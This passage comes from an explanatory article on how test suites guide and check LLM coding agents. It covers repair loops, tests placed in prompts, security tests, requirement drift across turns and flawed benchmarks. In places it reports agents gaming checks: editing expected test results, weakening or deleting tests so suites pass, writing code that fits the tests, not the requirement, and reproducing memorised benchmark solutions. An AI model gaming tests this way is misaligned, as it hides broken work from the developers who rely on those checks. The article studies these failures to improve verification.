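| Simple agent, MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax-M3 | 65.1% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| OpenCode, MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax-M3 | 72.0% | 89.2% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| Simple agent, Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
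| Simple agent, Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M3, the loop raised the score by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points. OpenCode's results show that these large gains don't depend on a primitive agent. But the researchers switched off the models' reasoning, which may have lowered the baseline. Newer models will probably also start with higher scores and have less to gain.

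In the controlled runs, the researchers replaced the tests that TDDev derives with the benchmark's human-written tests, converted into TDDev's format. These stood in for tests that a user had reviewed. The researchers checked the derived tests separately on all 101 descriptions and found that they covered 575 of the 647 human-written tests, or 88.9%. Many of the uncovered tests concerned details that the description didn't spell out, such as a confirmation message or the order of a list.

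But TDDev derived 2,377 tests, almost four times as many as people had written. The coverage figure doesn't measure how many of them expect the wrong result or demand something the customer doesn't want. The gain of 15.5 to 23.7 points is therefore evidence for a loop with good acceptance tests. The gain could be much smaller with derived tests that nobody has reviewed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each finished application by running the same human-written tests, all of which the agents had already seen. An application that passed these tests and failed at everything else would still have scored 100%. In some runs, Sonnet had also given the agent feedback during development, so the agent could adapt to Sonnet's quirks as a judge. This can't explain the whole gain, since agents that relied on MiniMax-M3's feedback improved by similar amounts when Sonnet judged them.

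**The quality of the feedback.** Qwen3.5 gained little or nothing from testing its own work. The researchers attribute this partly to its lower general ability, but it had the highest baseline of the three models, so it could evidently build applications. It was weak at testing them. It often wrote a faulty browser command and treated the failure as a fault in the application. In one case, the same faulty command used up all five rounds.

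With Qwen3.5 as the tester, 56.2% of test runs ended in failure, compared with 21.3% with Sonnet. The coding agent then repaired features that already worked, and 47.6% of the features that had passed later failed, compared with 14.7% with Sonnet. Replacing only the tester raised the final scores by 4.6 to 11.2 points. The comparison suggests that a reliable tester matters more than a strong coding model, although with just 20 applications, only the agentic version's improvement over the baseline was statistically significant.

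The researchers also tried the tester on ten tiny applications, each in a correct and a broken version. It reported a failure in all 20 tests of the broken versions, but also in 5 of 20 tests of the correct ones, for example because it looked for a button labelled "Add" when the button showed a plus sign. In a repair loop, such a mistake adds an unnecessary round. In an acceptance gate it does much more harm, because it can block a correct application. If each test wrongly failed 25% of the time, independently of the others, a correct application with six tests would fail at least one of them in 82% of cases. The 20 detections out of 20 don't prove that false passes are rare either, since this result is compatible with a false-pass rate of up to about 14%, and the faults were as obvious as a missing button.

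With Sonnet, the whole-project version used 1.5 million more tokens per application than the baseline, and the agentic version used 4.0 million more. Further rounds don't always raise the score. With the simple agent and MiniMax-M3, the whole-project score within the loop peaked in the third round and then fell slightly, so it is better to keep the highest-scoring version than the last one.

### Information or further attempts

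In the web experiment, the baseline agent had the same tests in its prompt, so the information in them cannot explain the gain. The other agents also had the test results and more rounds of work. Qwen3.5's own feedback shows that more rounds aren't enough by themselves. But no agent had five rounds without test results, so the gain from just reviewing the code again is unknown. It may be considerable, since reviewing and revising code without tests raised scores by about one to eight points in the experiments with TDD-Agent.

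Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, measured the effect of information alone. Their models had one attempt at each task, with no feedback and no choice among candidates. Four prompts contained the same description. The first added nothing, the second added example inputs, the third added the same inputs with correct outputs, and the fourth paired them with wrong outputs. The researchers removed the example inputs from the final tests. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B, averaged over three runs:

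| Benchmark | Description only | Inputs only | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 91.5% | 92.1% | 94.1% | 68.8% |
| MBPP+ | 72.2% | 76.2% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.4% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 51.2% |

On MBPP+, correct examples raised the score by 7.5 points, and a little over half of that gain came from the inputs alone. Even without the answer, an input shows the model what kind of data to expect. Adding the correct outputs raised scores by a further 3.5 to 7.5 points for all five models in the study. On the harder puzzles of LiveCodeBench, examples had no clear effect on any model. Tests in a prompt probably help most when the description is vague, as many in MBPP are, and least when the hard part is finding a method.

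Wrong expected outputs lowered scores more than correct ones raised them. On MBPP+, they lowered the score by 23.6 points compared with the description alone. At these rates, showing tests would lower the overall score if more than about a quarter of the tasks came with wholly wrong tests. Models often guess expected results wrongly, so someone should check generated tests before they go into a prompt. A tool can also use tests to get information from the user, as TiCoder does when it asks the user to judge one.

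A higher score still doesn't prove that a model adopted the rule behind the tests, since an example may only prompt it to reproduce a familiar solution. To test for this, the researchers wrote 20 vague descriptions that each allow two rules. For example, a description about duplicates could mean keeping the first copy of each value or keeping only the values that occur once. The model received each description twice with the same three inputs, first with outputs that follow one rule and then with outputs that follow the other. The resulting pair of programs counted as a success only if each program followed the rule behind its examples on 30 new inputs.

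Qwen3.6-27B's success rate on 120 such pairs was 60.6%, the figure mentioned earlier, although it never failed when the prompt stated the rule in words. The newer Qwen3.8-27B reached 65.8%, but the difference is too small to be certain that it is better. The three smaller models reached between 11.1% and 24.2%. All the models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might have helped them notice the rule.

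A pair failed if either program was wrong, so the 60.6% doesn't mean that Qwen3.6-27B ignored the tests in the other cases. It followed the first rule in 92.5% of cases and the second in 66.9%. The first rule was usually the one it chose when it had only the description. Given the inputs without the expected outputs, it followed the second rule in only about 24% of cases, so the expected outputs changed its behaviour considerably. Qwen3.8-27B switched rules every time for nine of the 20 descriptions and never for three others. A programmer who knows the rule should therefore state it in words as well as in tests.

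The same study found little relation between how well tests catch errors and how much they help a model when included in the prompt. For each of 180 tasks, the researchers chose one set of three tests that caught many faulty programs and another that caught few. On a separate collection of faulty programs, mostly small edits to the reference implementation, the strong sets caught 92.3% and the weak sets 62.0%. Models shown the strong sets wrote correct programs about as often as those shown the weak sets, with differences between −0.6 and +1.1 percentage points. The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit of a few points, but it suggests leaving the strongest tests out of the prompt and saving them for the acceptance check, since the model loses little by not seeing them.

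### Security tests

Ordinary tests rarely check whether an attacker can misuse a program. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave models security tests along with functional ones. They tested four Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 31 small Python tasks from three benchmarks, with five runs per task. A program counted as correct only if it passed hidden tests of both kinds, because a program can be secure simply by doing nothing. The hidden tests covered different behaviours and forms of attack from the tests the models saw.

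For two of the benchmarks, the researchers built the tests with help from models. They checked each set of tests on a secure program and a vulnerable one, and three doctoral students reviewed the results. Yunhao Liang is the first author of this study, the survey, the class study and the study of paired rules, so their findings don't come from four independent groups.

Putting the visible tests in the prompt raised the share of correct programs by 19.3 percentage points on average. The share rose in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and fell in two. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score rose from 15.6% to 40.0% on CWEval, a gain of 11 runs out of 45, but fell from 45.5% to 41.8% on SALLM. That drop is only 2 runs out of 55 and may be chance.

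The small fall on SALLM masked a larger drop in security. More of the model's programs worked, but the share that passed the security tests fell from 74.5% to 56.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on CodeGuard+ also fell with tests, from 89.1% to 81.8%, a difference of 4 runs out of 55. With only 31 tasks, none of the study's comparisons between methods was statistically significant, including the favourable ones.

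To measure the effect of repair separately from that of the prompt, the researchers saved 465 programs that the models had written from the descriptions alone. Of these, 252 failed the visible tests. The models were shown the failure messages and allowed up to two revisions, which corrected 80 wrong programs and broke no correct ones. Better first drafts can't explain this gain, because the drafts were identical. Part of it might come from the extra attempts rather than the failure messages, since no group revised its programs without seeing a message.

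The form of the messages made little difference. The 80 repairs came from short, selected messages that put security failures first. Sending all the raw messages repaired 83 programs and made three worse. Each method did better than the other on six of the 465 programs, and they tied on the remaining 453.

### Errors in accepted code

The security study is the only one of these that directly reports how many accepted programs were wrong. The studies of classes, small web pages, web applications and paired rules report average scores, which can't show what a gate achieves. In this table, a program is accepted if it passes all the visible tests and wrong if it then fails a hidden one. Each row starts from 465 runs:

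| What the model received | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 213 | 12 | 5.6% |
| Description and failure messages | 360 | 50 | 13.9% |
| Description and visible tests | 389 | 73 | 18.8% |

In the first row, the model wrote its programs without seeing the tests, so the tests serve only as an acceptance check. They accept fewer than half of the programs, but 94.4% of the accepted programs are correct. Putting the tests in the prompt adds 115 correct programs and 61 wrong ones to those accepted. This is worthwhile only if a wrong program does less than about 1.9 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Failure messages add 109 correct programs and 38 wrong ones, so the limit for that change is about 2.9. These limits are rough because the totals mix easy and hard tasks. An average score would have shown the improvement but not the increase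 in wrong programs accepted.

In Mathews and Nagappan's CodeChef results, 581 of 1,100 problems ended with a program that passed the visible tests, but only 333 of those programs also passed the hidden ones. The other 43% were wrong or too slow. The failure rate was 36% for programs that GPT-4 wrote from the description alone, 60% for those it wrote after seeing the tests, and 55% for those it repaired. The last two groups contain the problems that GPT-4 failed on its first attempt, so part of the increase reflects their difficulty. Whatever the cause, passing the visible tests is weaker evidence that a program is correct when the model needed those tests to write or repair it.

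A repair loop can also use tests to reject changes. The method in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) finalizes its tests before the model writes any code. It then accepts a repair only if it improves the functional or the security score and lowers neither. This rule would stop a model from improving security by breaking a feature, as long as a test covers that feature.

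## Keeping earlier requirements intact as software changes

Most software keeps changing after its first release, and with each new request a model may undo something an earlier request required. This drift is easy to miss because people check the feature they just asked for and seldom recheck the old ones.

### How a third request breaks the first

Suppose the shop makes three requests for `remove_duplicates` over a few months:

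1. Remove every number that occurs more than once, and keep the others in their original order.
2. Accept numbers stored as text too, because an old customer file contains them.
3. Handle 100,000 customers in under a second.

The one-line `drop_repeated` satisfies the first request, and an extra line that converts text to numbers satisfies the second. But recounting the list for each element would take 10 billion comparisons for 100,000 customers. The third request therefore needs a different method, and a model might write this:

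```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    seen, repeated = set(), set()
    for x in map(int, numbers):
        if x in seen:
            repeated.add(x)
        seen.add(x)
    return list(seen - repeated)
```

This version is fast and still accepts text. But the set loses the order, so [4,2,3,2,1] now gives [1,3,4] instead of [4,3,1]. If the shop tests only the speed, it will accept the new code. An accumulated suite keeps the tests from every request that is still in force:

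```python
import time

def test_keeps_order():      # request 1
    assert remove_duplicates([4, 2, 3, 2, 1]) == [4, 3, 1]

def test_accepts_text():     # request 2
    assert remove_duplicates(["3", 3, "5"]) == [5]

def test_is_fast():          # request 3
    numbers = list(range(100_000))
    start = time.perf_counter()
    remove_duplicates(numbers)
    assert time.perf_counter() - start < 1
```

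| Code written for | Order test | Text test | Speed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | Pass | Not written yet | Not written yet |
| Request 2 | Pass | Pass | Not written yet |
| Request 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

With [1,2,3,2,4], the order test would miss the fault, since small whole numbers usually come out of a Python set in ascending order.

Small risks add up over a long series of changes. Suppose each change has a probability d of breaking some earlier requirement, the suite detects a share c of these breaks, and the programmer repairs every break it detects. If the changes are independent, the chance that all earlier requirements survive n changes is

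$$\bigl(1-d(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

If each change has a 5% chance of breaking an earlier requirement (d = 5%) and there are no regression tests, the requirement has a 36% chance of still being met after 20 changes. With a test suite that detects 80% of the breaks so they can be fixed, the chance is 82%.

### A broken requirement or an outdated test

Now suppose the shop makes a fourth request, for the numbers in ascending order. Correct code now returns [1,3,4], and the order test fails with the same message as before, but this time because the test is outdated. A developer can't tell the two cases apart from the failure alone, because it shows only that the output doesn't match an old expectation.

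When a test fails, the record of requests can show whether the code is wrong or the test is out of date. The comments in the suite above link each test to its request, so a programmer can look up where the expected result [4,3,1] came from and whether a later request replaced it. If none did, the code has broken a requirement. Here the fourth request replaced it, so the programmer should change the expected result to [1,3,4] and keep the test, because it also checks that both copies of 2 disappear.

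An agent told only to make all the tests pass could also edit the test's expected result after the third request. The suite would then pass even though the code no longer kept the required order, so any change to an expected result needs a request that justifies it.

### Eight requests in a row

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of its working behaviour LLM-written code loses over a series of requests in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*. They turned each of the 542 short Python tasks in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ into an eight-turn conversation. The first turn asks for the original function. The other seven use the same wording for every task and ask the model to change its code while preserving the earlier requirements. The model sees the whole conversation so far at each turn.

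After every turn, the researchers reran the benchmark's original tests. The sixth turn moves the function into a class, so from then on they adapted the way the tests call the code but left the assertions unchanged. This table gives the average percentage of a task's original tests that still passed:

| Turn and request | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Qwen3 32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
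|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the function | 90.2 | 87.6 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 76.1 |
| 2. Reject invalid inputs | 79.9 | 81.3 | 75.4 | 62.8 | 71.3 | 63.0 |
| 3. Accept numbers as text | 75.9 | 80.4 | 63.5 | 49.5 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
| 4. Store earlier results for reuse | 75.1 | 78.4 | 62.4 | 59.3 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| 5. Add new functionality | 75.1 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 63.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| 6. Turn the function into a class | 74.9 | 78.5 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 56.8 | 47.4 |
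| 7. Add logging and call statistics | 74.8 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 59.7 | 49.9 | 47.7 |
| 8. Make the algorithm faster | 72.4 | 75.8 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 31.6 |

Every model ended below its starting point, and between 40% and 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had worked. Even among tasks where a model passed every test at the first turn, 46% to 82%, depending on the model, had at least one failing test at the end.

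For five of the six models, the largest loss came when they had to add validation or accept text. Llama lost the most at the last turn, when it had to speed up the algorithm. Ma and colleagues conclude that later turns rarely restore lost behaviour, but their figures show partial recoveries. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, for example, rose from 24.7% at the third turn to 56.8% at the sixth.

The losses are probably smaller for current models, since the six tested models are old. The tests also cover only the first requirement, so they can't show whether the logging from turn 7 survived turn 8, or whether the model added any logging at all. A model that ignored most of the later requests would score well, so the measure captures only part of the drift.

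### What goes wrong

Four of the researchers independently classified 384 test failures from all turns and models to find out why the tests failed. They agreed unanimously on 277 of them.

| Type of failure | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Over-guarding | A new check rejects an input that is valid | 28.6% |
| Semantic collision | New logic contradicts old logic and gives a wrong result | 26.6% |
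| Context loss | The model forgets or overwrites an earlier constraint | 16.4% |
| First-turn error | The original function was already wrong | 12.5% |
| Complexity collapse | The code grows until it is cut off or has syntax errors | 9.9% |
| Partial recall | The model keeps the structure but loses details | 4.7% |
| Regression via omission | The model drops necessary code when it rewrites the program | 0.8% |
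| Mismatched interfaces or parts | The new and old code don't fit together | 0.5% |

In `remove_duplicates`, over-guarding might mean raising an error for an empty list instead of returning an empty list. Over-guarding and semantic collisions together account for more than half of the failures, and the two kinds of forgetting account for 21%, so most failures came from combining old and new behaviour incorrectly. The exact shares depend on the experiment, because every conversation asked for stricter validation and then for more permissive input, which gave the models many chances to over-guard.

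### The Verification Gate

Ma and colleagues tried two remedies on two of the models. The first, a recap, lists all the earlier requirements again before each new request. The second, the Verification Gate, runs the original tests after each turn and compares the share that pass with the share from the turn before. If it has fallen and an earlier passing version exists, these steps follow:

1. The gate rejects the new code.
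2. The model receives the number of failed tests, the last passing version in full and the current request.
3. The model gets one more attempt.
4. The gate keeps this attempt if it passes at least as many tests as the rejected code. Otherwise it restores the rejected code.

| Model and method | Tests passed at turn 1 | Tests passed at turn 8 | Tasks with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no remedy | 87.6% | 75.8% | 43.2% |
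| DeepSeek-V3, recap | 91.2% | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, gate | 91.1% | 87.9% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, both | 90.5% | 87.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no remedy | 76.1% | 31.6% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recap | 76.1% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gate | 76.1% | 47.3% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 76.1% | 42.3% | 59.4% |

The gate worked much better than the recap, and adding the recap to the gate did not help. DeepSeek's final scores slightly overstate the effect of both remedies, because its first-turn score varied by more than three points between runs and the remedies take effect only from the second turn. The loss from the first turn to the last is a fairer comparison. It was 11.8 points with no remedy, 11.1 with the recap and 3.2 with the gate.

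The gate works better than the recap because it uses information the recap lacks. Running a test with an empty list reveals that the new code crashes on one, which repeating "accept numbers as text" can't do. The gate added a moderate amount of extra work, rejecting code about once per eight-turn conversation with DeepSeek and 2.3 times with Llama.

The experiment favours the gate in two ways, however. The gate chooses between versions using the same tests that determine the final score, so its gain would probably be smaller on hidden tests. Those tests also cover only the first requirement, so a second attempt that returned the old version unchanged would count as a success at every turn except the sixth, which needs a class. A gate for real software has to run the new request's tests along with the old ones.

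This gate is also more lenient than the acceptance gates described earlier. If the second attempt fails more tests than the first, the gate accepts the first despite its regression and compares the next turn with that lower score. A strict gate would keep the last passing version and report that the new request remains unfinished.

### Telling the agent which tests to run

In a large project, the full suite may take too long to run after every edit, so an agent has to choose which tests to run. The tool in Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), *TDAD*, helps with this choice. It reads the project's code and records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which tests exercise which code. It then scores each test by how closely it is connected to the changed code:

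$$\text{score} = 0.7 \times \text{weight of the link} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence in it}$$

A test that directly exercises the changed function scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1.0, or about 0.97. A test connected only by an import scores 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.45, or about 0.49. The agent receives the result as a text file that maps source files to tests, with 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

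Alonso and colleagues tried this on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified with a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, small enough for an ordinary computer. They compared a plain prompt, a prompt with instructions to follow TDD, and a version that added the test map:

| | Plain prompt | TDD instructions | TDD with test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
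| Regression tests that failed | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches with any regression | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Patches that failed every regression test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The TDD instructions raised the share of failed regression tests, and the map lowered it to less than a third of its original level. But the number of patches that broke at least one test hardly changed, and their share of all patches rose from 30% to about a third in both TDD versions. Neither the instructions nor the map helped the agent solve more issues.

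A few patches that broke many tests explain the difference. Alonso and colleagues list five issues with severe regressions. On one, the patch written with the plain prompt failed all 322 regression tests, while the patch written with the map failed 12. On the other four, the agent with the map produced no patch, so it neither broke nor fixed anything. Without these five issues, there are 156 failed tests with the plain prompt, 112 with the TDD instructions and 143 with the map, so the map's advantage and the harm from the TDD instructions both disappear.

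Picking out the worst cases afterwards shows how much the headline percentages depend on a handful of patches, though it is not a fair way to estimate an effect. Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests. They report that every regression came from a patch that had failed to solve its issue.

In a second trial with another small model and 25 issues, adding the map raised the number solved from 6 to 8, and neither version caused any regressions. The trial included too few issues to show a benefit, but such a map is still a sensible way to find likely failures early. Because it relies on reading the code, it misses connections that arise only while the program runs, which is a good reason to run the full suite before accepting a patch.

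### Benchmarks with longer histories

Of three benchmarks that test agents on larger programs, *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the shop's three requests. Its 36 problems have 196 steps in total, and at each step the agent has to extend its earlier code. One problem starts with a search tool for Python files and later adds other programming languages, so an agent that assumes Python in every function has to rewrite much of its program. The agent never sees the tests, and those from earlier steps still apply as regression tests.

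In November 2026, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page listed these results among others. For each model, the table shows the version with the highest score on all tests, old and new:

| Model | Passes the main new tests | Passes all new tests | Passes all tests, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 67.9% | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
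| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.5% | 27.6% | 13.3% |

GPT-6 Astra passed all the new tests at 62 steps, but at 30 of those its program failed a test from an earlier step. Not all of these failures are drift. If the agent makes a mistake at the second step and never corrects it, the program will fail the same test at every later step, although nothing that once worked has broken. The gap between the last two columns therefore includes both uncorrected mistakes and regressions.

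Progress on this benchmark has been slow. The best model in the original study, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of steps, only three steps fewer than GPT-6 Astra. When Orlanski and colleagues told three models to avoid bloated code, the models wrote cleaner programs, but the share of steps that passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly whether working behaviour breaks. It uses 100 tasks from real Python projects, spanning 233 days of development on average. The published release has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026). Two agents start from the old version of the code and have up to 20 rounds to pass the newer version's tests. In each round, one agent reads the failed tests and writes at most five requirements, and the other changes the code to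 meet them.

Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so on more than half. For 12 of the 20, regressions became more frequent in later rounds. These results date from March 2026. The agents could not run tests, and the benchmark ran them only between rounds, so the figures measure how often agents break things when they can't check their own work. Most teams would put them in an easier situation.

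*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the release notes for the next version of a project and asked them to make all the changes at once. The 48 tasks have an average of 874 tests each. Besides the share of tasks solved, the paper reports a partial-progress score, the share of the required new behaviour that works. This score drops to zero if any regression test fails, so an agent can't make up for broken features by adding new ones.

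GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of the tasks in SWE-EVO. The SWE-EVO abstract gives 25%, from GPT-5.4, as the best result, but the detailed results show GLM-4.7 at 39.6%. GLM-4.7 reached that score in an agent program called SWE-agent but solved only 4.2% in OpenHands, so the software around a model can matter more than the model. A task also counts as unsolved if the agent simply left out a new feature, so the share of tasks solved measures the difficulty of large changes more than requirement drift.

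### When the tests change too

An accumulated test suite protects earlier requirements only as long as its expected results stay the same or change for a good reason. In early 2026, Matteo Vaccari of the software consultancy Thoughtworks asked 26 developers at an organisation that relied heavily on coding agents whether they trusted their tests. Vaccari (2026) reports in *Tests as data* that they didn't trust them much. The developers had reviewed the tests when the agents first wrote them, but the agents kept rewriting both code and tests as they added features, so the developers were no longer sure what the tests checked.

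Tests can drift this way even when the agent doesn't intend to cheat, which is a separate problem. An agent cleaning up the order test might sort both lists before comparing them, perhaps to make the test less strict. The suite would still pass, but it would no longer check the order.

Vaccari argues that developers become the customers when AI writes the code, so customer tests should be the main contract between people and agents. He proposes moving that contract out of test code and into data that people can read. For the shop, it might look like this:

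| Request | Numbers | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 1 |
| 1 | 5, 5, 5 | (empty) |
| 2 | "3", 3, "5" | 5 |

A short program reads each row of the table, calls `remove_duplicates` and compares the results. The shop's owner can check the table without knowing Python, and the team can deny agents permission to change the file. When the shop asks for ascending order, a person changes one cell from "4, 3, 1" to "1, 3, 4", and the version history shows which requirement changed. If the expectations are scattered through test code, the same change may be hard to find among hundreds of rewritten lines.

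The idea builds on older practices, such as running tests from tables with a tool called Fit. Teams once had to write and maintain special software to read such tables, and Vaccari points out that this now takes little effort with AI. The program that reads the table needs protection too, because an agent that can edit the program could make it skip rows or ignore the order. Some tests also can't be written as tables.

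The interviews show that developers at one organisation had lost confidence in their tests, but they don't measure how often agents had actually weakened one. Vaccari also cites industry reports of rising bug rates, including a 28.7% increase in bugs per pull request, and suggests worse tests as one plausible but unestablished cause.

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,882 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse) from five coding agents. Of these, 1,500, or 31%, modified existing tests. Some of these edits will have been necessary because a requirement or an interface had changed, so 1,500 is an upper limit on how many pull requests weakened an existing test by editing it. The true number may be much lower.

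Deleted tests are a clearer warning sign. In one small group of Java pull requests whose test changes did not increase coverage of the agents' new code, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. Here too, some of the deleted tests may have been outdated.

More often, agents changed no tests, as in 50.4% of the 4,387 pull requests that changed the program itself. Among the merged pull requests that the researchers could run, existing tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they executed none of the changed lines, so a regression suite could pass without testing the change.

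The agents' tests raised coverage by 15.6 percentage points in Java and 9.6 in Python, but most pull requests with test changes showed no gain. Coverage was weakest for error handling, where 81% of the Python lines were never executed. In Orlanski and colleagues' experiments, the pass rate for error-handling tests also fell from 80.1% at the first step to 62.2% at the last, a larger drop than for tests of ordinary functions. Requirements such as "refuse an order with no address" therefore deserve their own rows in the table.

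A team can check whether its tests have drifted by running the previous release's tests, unaltered, on the new code, including any that the agent has since edited or deleted. A requested change should explain each failure. If the interface has changed, the team can adapt the calls and keep the expected results the same, as Ma and colleagues did when their functions became classes. It also helps to keep a few programs that the suite once rejected and run the rewritten suite on them. If it accepts the version of `remove_duplicates` that loses the order, and the shop still requires that order, the rewrite has removed a necessary check.

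## Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

A wrong program can pass because no test tries the input that would expose it, because no test checks the property it violates, or because the agent wrote it to fit the tests instead of the requirement. In the shop's mailing program, `remove_duplicates` may lose the order only on lists longer than any in the tests. A test with a longer list would expose this. `send_newsletter` may deliver every message but also copy the customers' addresses to a file that anyone in the office can open. A check on files would expose the leak. Or the agent may have written a function that gives the expected results for the tested lists and wrong ones for most others. To expose this, the shop needs a list that the agent has never seen.

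### Inputs that no test tries

In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues showed how much short test suites miss in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* One HumanEval task asks for the elements common to two lists, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's answer worked like this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
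```

The last line turns the sorted list back into a set, which doesn't keep the order. In one of the original tests, the inputs are [5,3,2,8] and [3,2], and the set happens to come out as [2,3], so the program passes. Given [6,8,1] for both inputs, it returns [8,1,6].

The researchers' tool, EvalPlus, finds such inputs automatically. A model generates varied inputs for each task, and EvalPlus alters them repeatedly, for example by changing a number or repeating part of a list. It then runs the benchmark's reference implementation on each new input to get the expected result. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has 80 times as many tests as the original, and 26 models scored up to 28.9% lower on it. Those models are now out of date, but many of the experiments described above still use HumanEval+ as their hidden check. The method depends on a correct reference implementation, and the researchers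 found defects in HumanEval's reference implementations for 18 of the 164 tasks.

Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, has 731 public tasks from real projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which five engineers reviewed each suspicious task. In about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), the problem they named most often was low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. A parallel review by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

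Tests for a large program may miss failures that would show up in a day's ordinary use. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had Claude agents rewrite ten Linux utilities in C from their manuals, without letting them read or run the original programs. The agents listed the features in each manual, wrote tests for every feature, and then wrote the code. Their version of `make`, which builds software from a file of instructions, passed all their own tests and went through more than 20 rounds of auditing by other agents, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program.

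The researchers discovered this when they tried to use it to build the Linux kernel in three configurations and 17 other packages, including the PostgreSQL database. The failed builds exposed many missing features, and fixing them took about another week. Real builds combine features that the agents had tested one at a time, and these packages were written independently of the agents' interpretation of the manual.

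In the tests for `less`, a program for viewing text, the assertions were more at fault than the inputs. The agents' version accepted eleven options and then ignored them. This went undetected through four audits and a suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. Shafique and colleagues suggest a separate review that sorts tests by whether they check a visible effect or only that the program ran. Mutation testing could also have exposed the gap, because no test would fail if the line that stores an unused option were deleted.

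### Tests that refuse correct code

Adding tests is useful only if they accept every correct program. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to meet that standard, and three experts reviewed each task before its release in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many tests reject correct code, and models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

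OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its older model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 82 tasks:

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the code that the task doesn't mention | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the task doesn't ask for | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

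One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails on import. Another task describes one bug in a function for modular roots, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, so a model that fixes only the described bug still fails.

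The 59.4% that OpenAI reports applies only to this difficult subset. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. If nobody could solve those 82 from their descriptions, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly call for. The model's reasoning included a reference to Django introducing a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or descriptions from memory. So when a test checks for something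 the requirement doesn't specify, passing it may be better evidence of memory than of skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that advice too. In its audit, agents judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken and engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions.

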